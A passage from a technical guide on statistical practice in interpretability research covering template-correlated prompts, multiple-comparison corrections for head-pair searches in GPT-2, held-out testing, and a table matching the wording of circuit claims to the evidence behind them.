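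Prompts from one template aren't independent. If 400 prompts come from 15 templates and the interactions within a template have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 112 independent prompts. Adding more prompts from the same templates could never raise that number above 150. Dahiya and Blondin therefore resample the templates first and then the prompts within each template. On their stricter measure, replacing the harmful heads helped in all four models, but the intervals from this resampling excluded zero in only two. For natural text, the first step is to resample documents instead of templates.

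### Searching on one set of prompts and testing on another

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. If none of them interacted, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still flag about 515. With 400 prompts per pair and $s = 1.3$, the largest estimate would typically be around 0.25 by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2009 study of the same problem in brain imaging, which used a dead salmon to argue that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons.

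The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If every pair of heads is tested, this raises the sample needed to detect an interaction of 0.2 from 332 prompts to about 1,240. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and suits a search whose results will be tested again. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results are false, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Tests of pairs that share a head may not meet that condition.

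It often takes less compute to search on one set of prompts, choose perhaps 20 pairs, and test only those on fresh prompts. With a Bonferroni correction for those 20 tests, detecting the same interaction takes about 630 prompts. If the test covers two distributions, there are 40 tests to correct for. The search should also cover both distributions, because a search on templates alone will miss pairs that are redundant only on natural text.

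Dahiya and Blondin's splits are a good model for this. They selected heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, and fixed the list. They divided the remaining names and templates into two groups, using one to calculate the replacement values and the other to measure the effect. The search may also need several random seeds. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), 84% of heads counted as helping or hindering in at least one seed, but only a small fraction did so in every seed.

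These corrections assume that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks significant produces extra false positives. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks and are designed for searches where each result affects what to test next. Methods for this are still at an early stage, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing frameworks for circuits as something statisticians could develop.

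### Judging a published claim

The same survey reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or will generalize. Until there is one, a reader can compare a claim's wording with the tests behind it:

| What the study tested | What it omitted | Strongest wording the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Top activating texts from one corpus | Other corpora, weaker activations, interventions | "In this corpus, the feature's highest activations occur on legal text" |
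| A probe on a random held-out split | Other distributions, conflict cases, interventions | "A linear probe can read this label from this layer on data of this kind" |
| A circuit's average faithfulness on one dataset | Other inputs, the worst prompts, repeated extractions | "On average, this circuit reproduces most of the measured behaviour on these prompts" |
| One component removed on one distribution, with a large effect | Other inputs and replacement values | "On these prompts, replacing A's output in this way lowers performance" |
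| One component removed on one distribution, with little effect | Joint removals, other inputs | "On these prompts, the model can do the task without A while the other components are intact" |
| Single removals on several distributions | Joint removals | "Removing A alone costs 0.1 on the templates and 0.9 on the natural text" |
| Single and joint removals on one distribution | Other distributions | "On these templates, A and B can replace each other" |
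| Single and joint removals on several distributions, with fresh prompts and random control sets | Other models, untested inputs, further substitutes | "In this model, A and B can replace each other on these templates, but we found no sign of this on the natural text we tested" |
| Copy suppression: head 10.7 on OpenWebText, and the name movers removed on IOI sentences | Removing the name movers and negative heads together on ordinary text; a full account of when head 10.7 attends | "Copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's direct effect on OpenWebText, measured by KL divergence, and the negative heads supply 39% of the self-repair measured on IOI sentences" |
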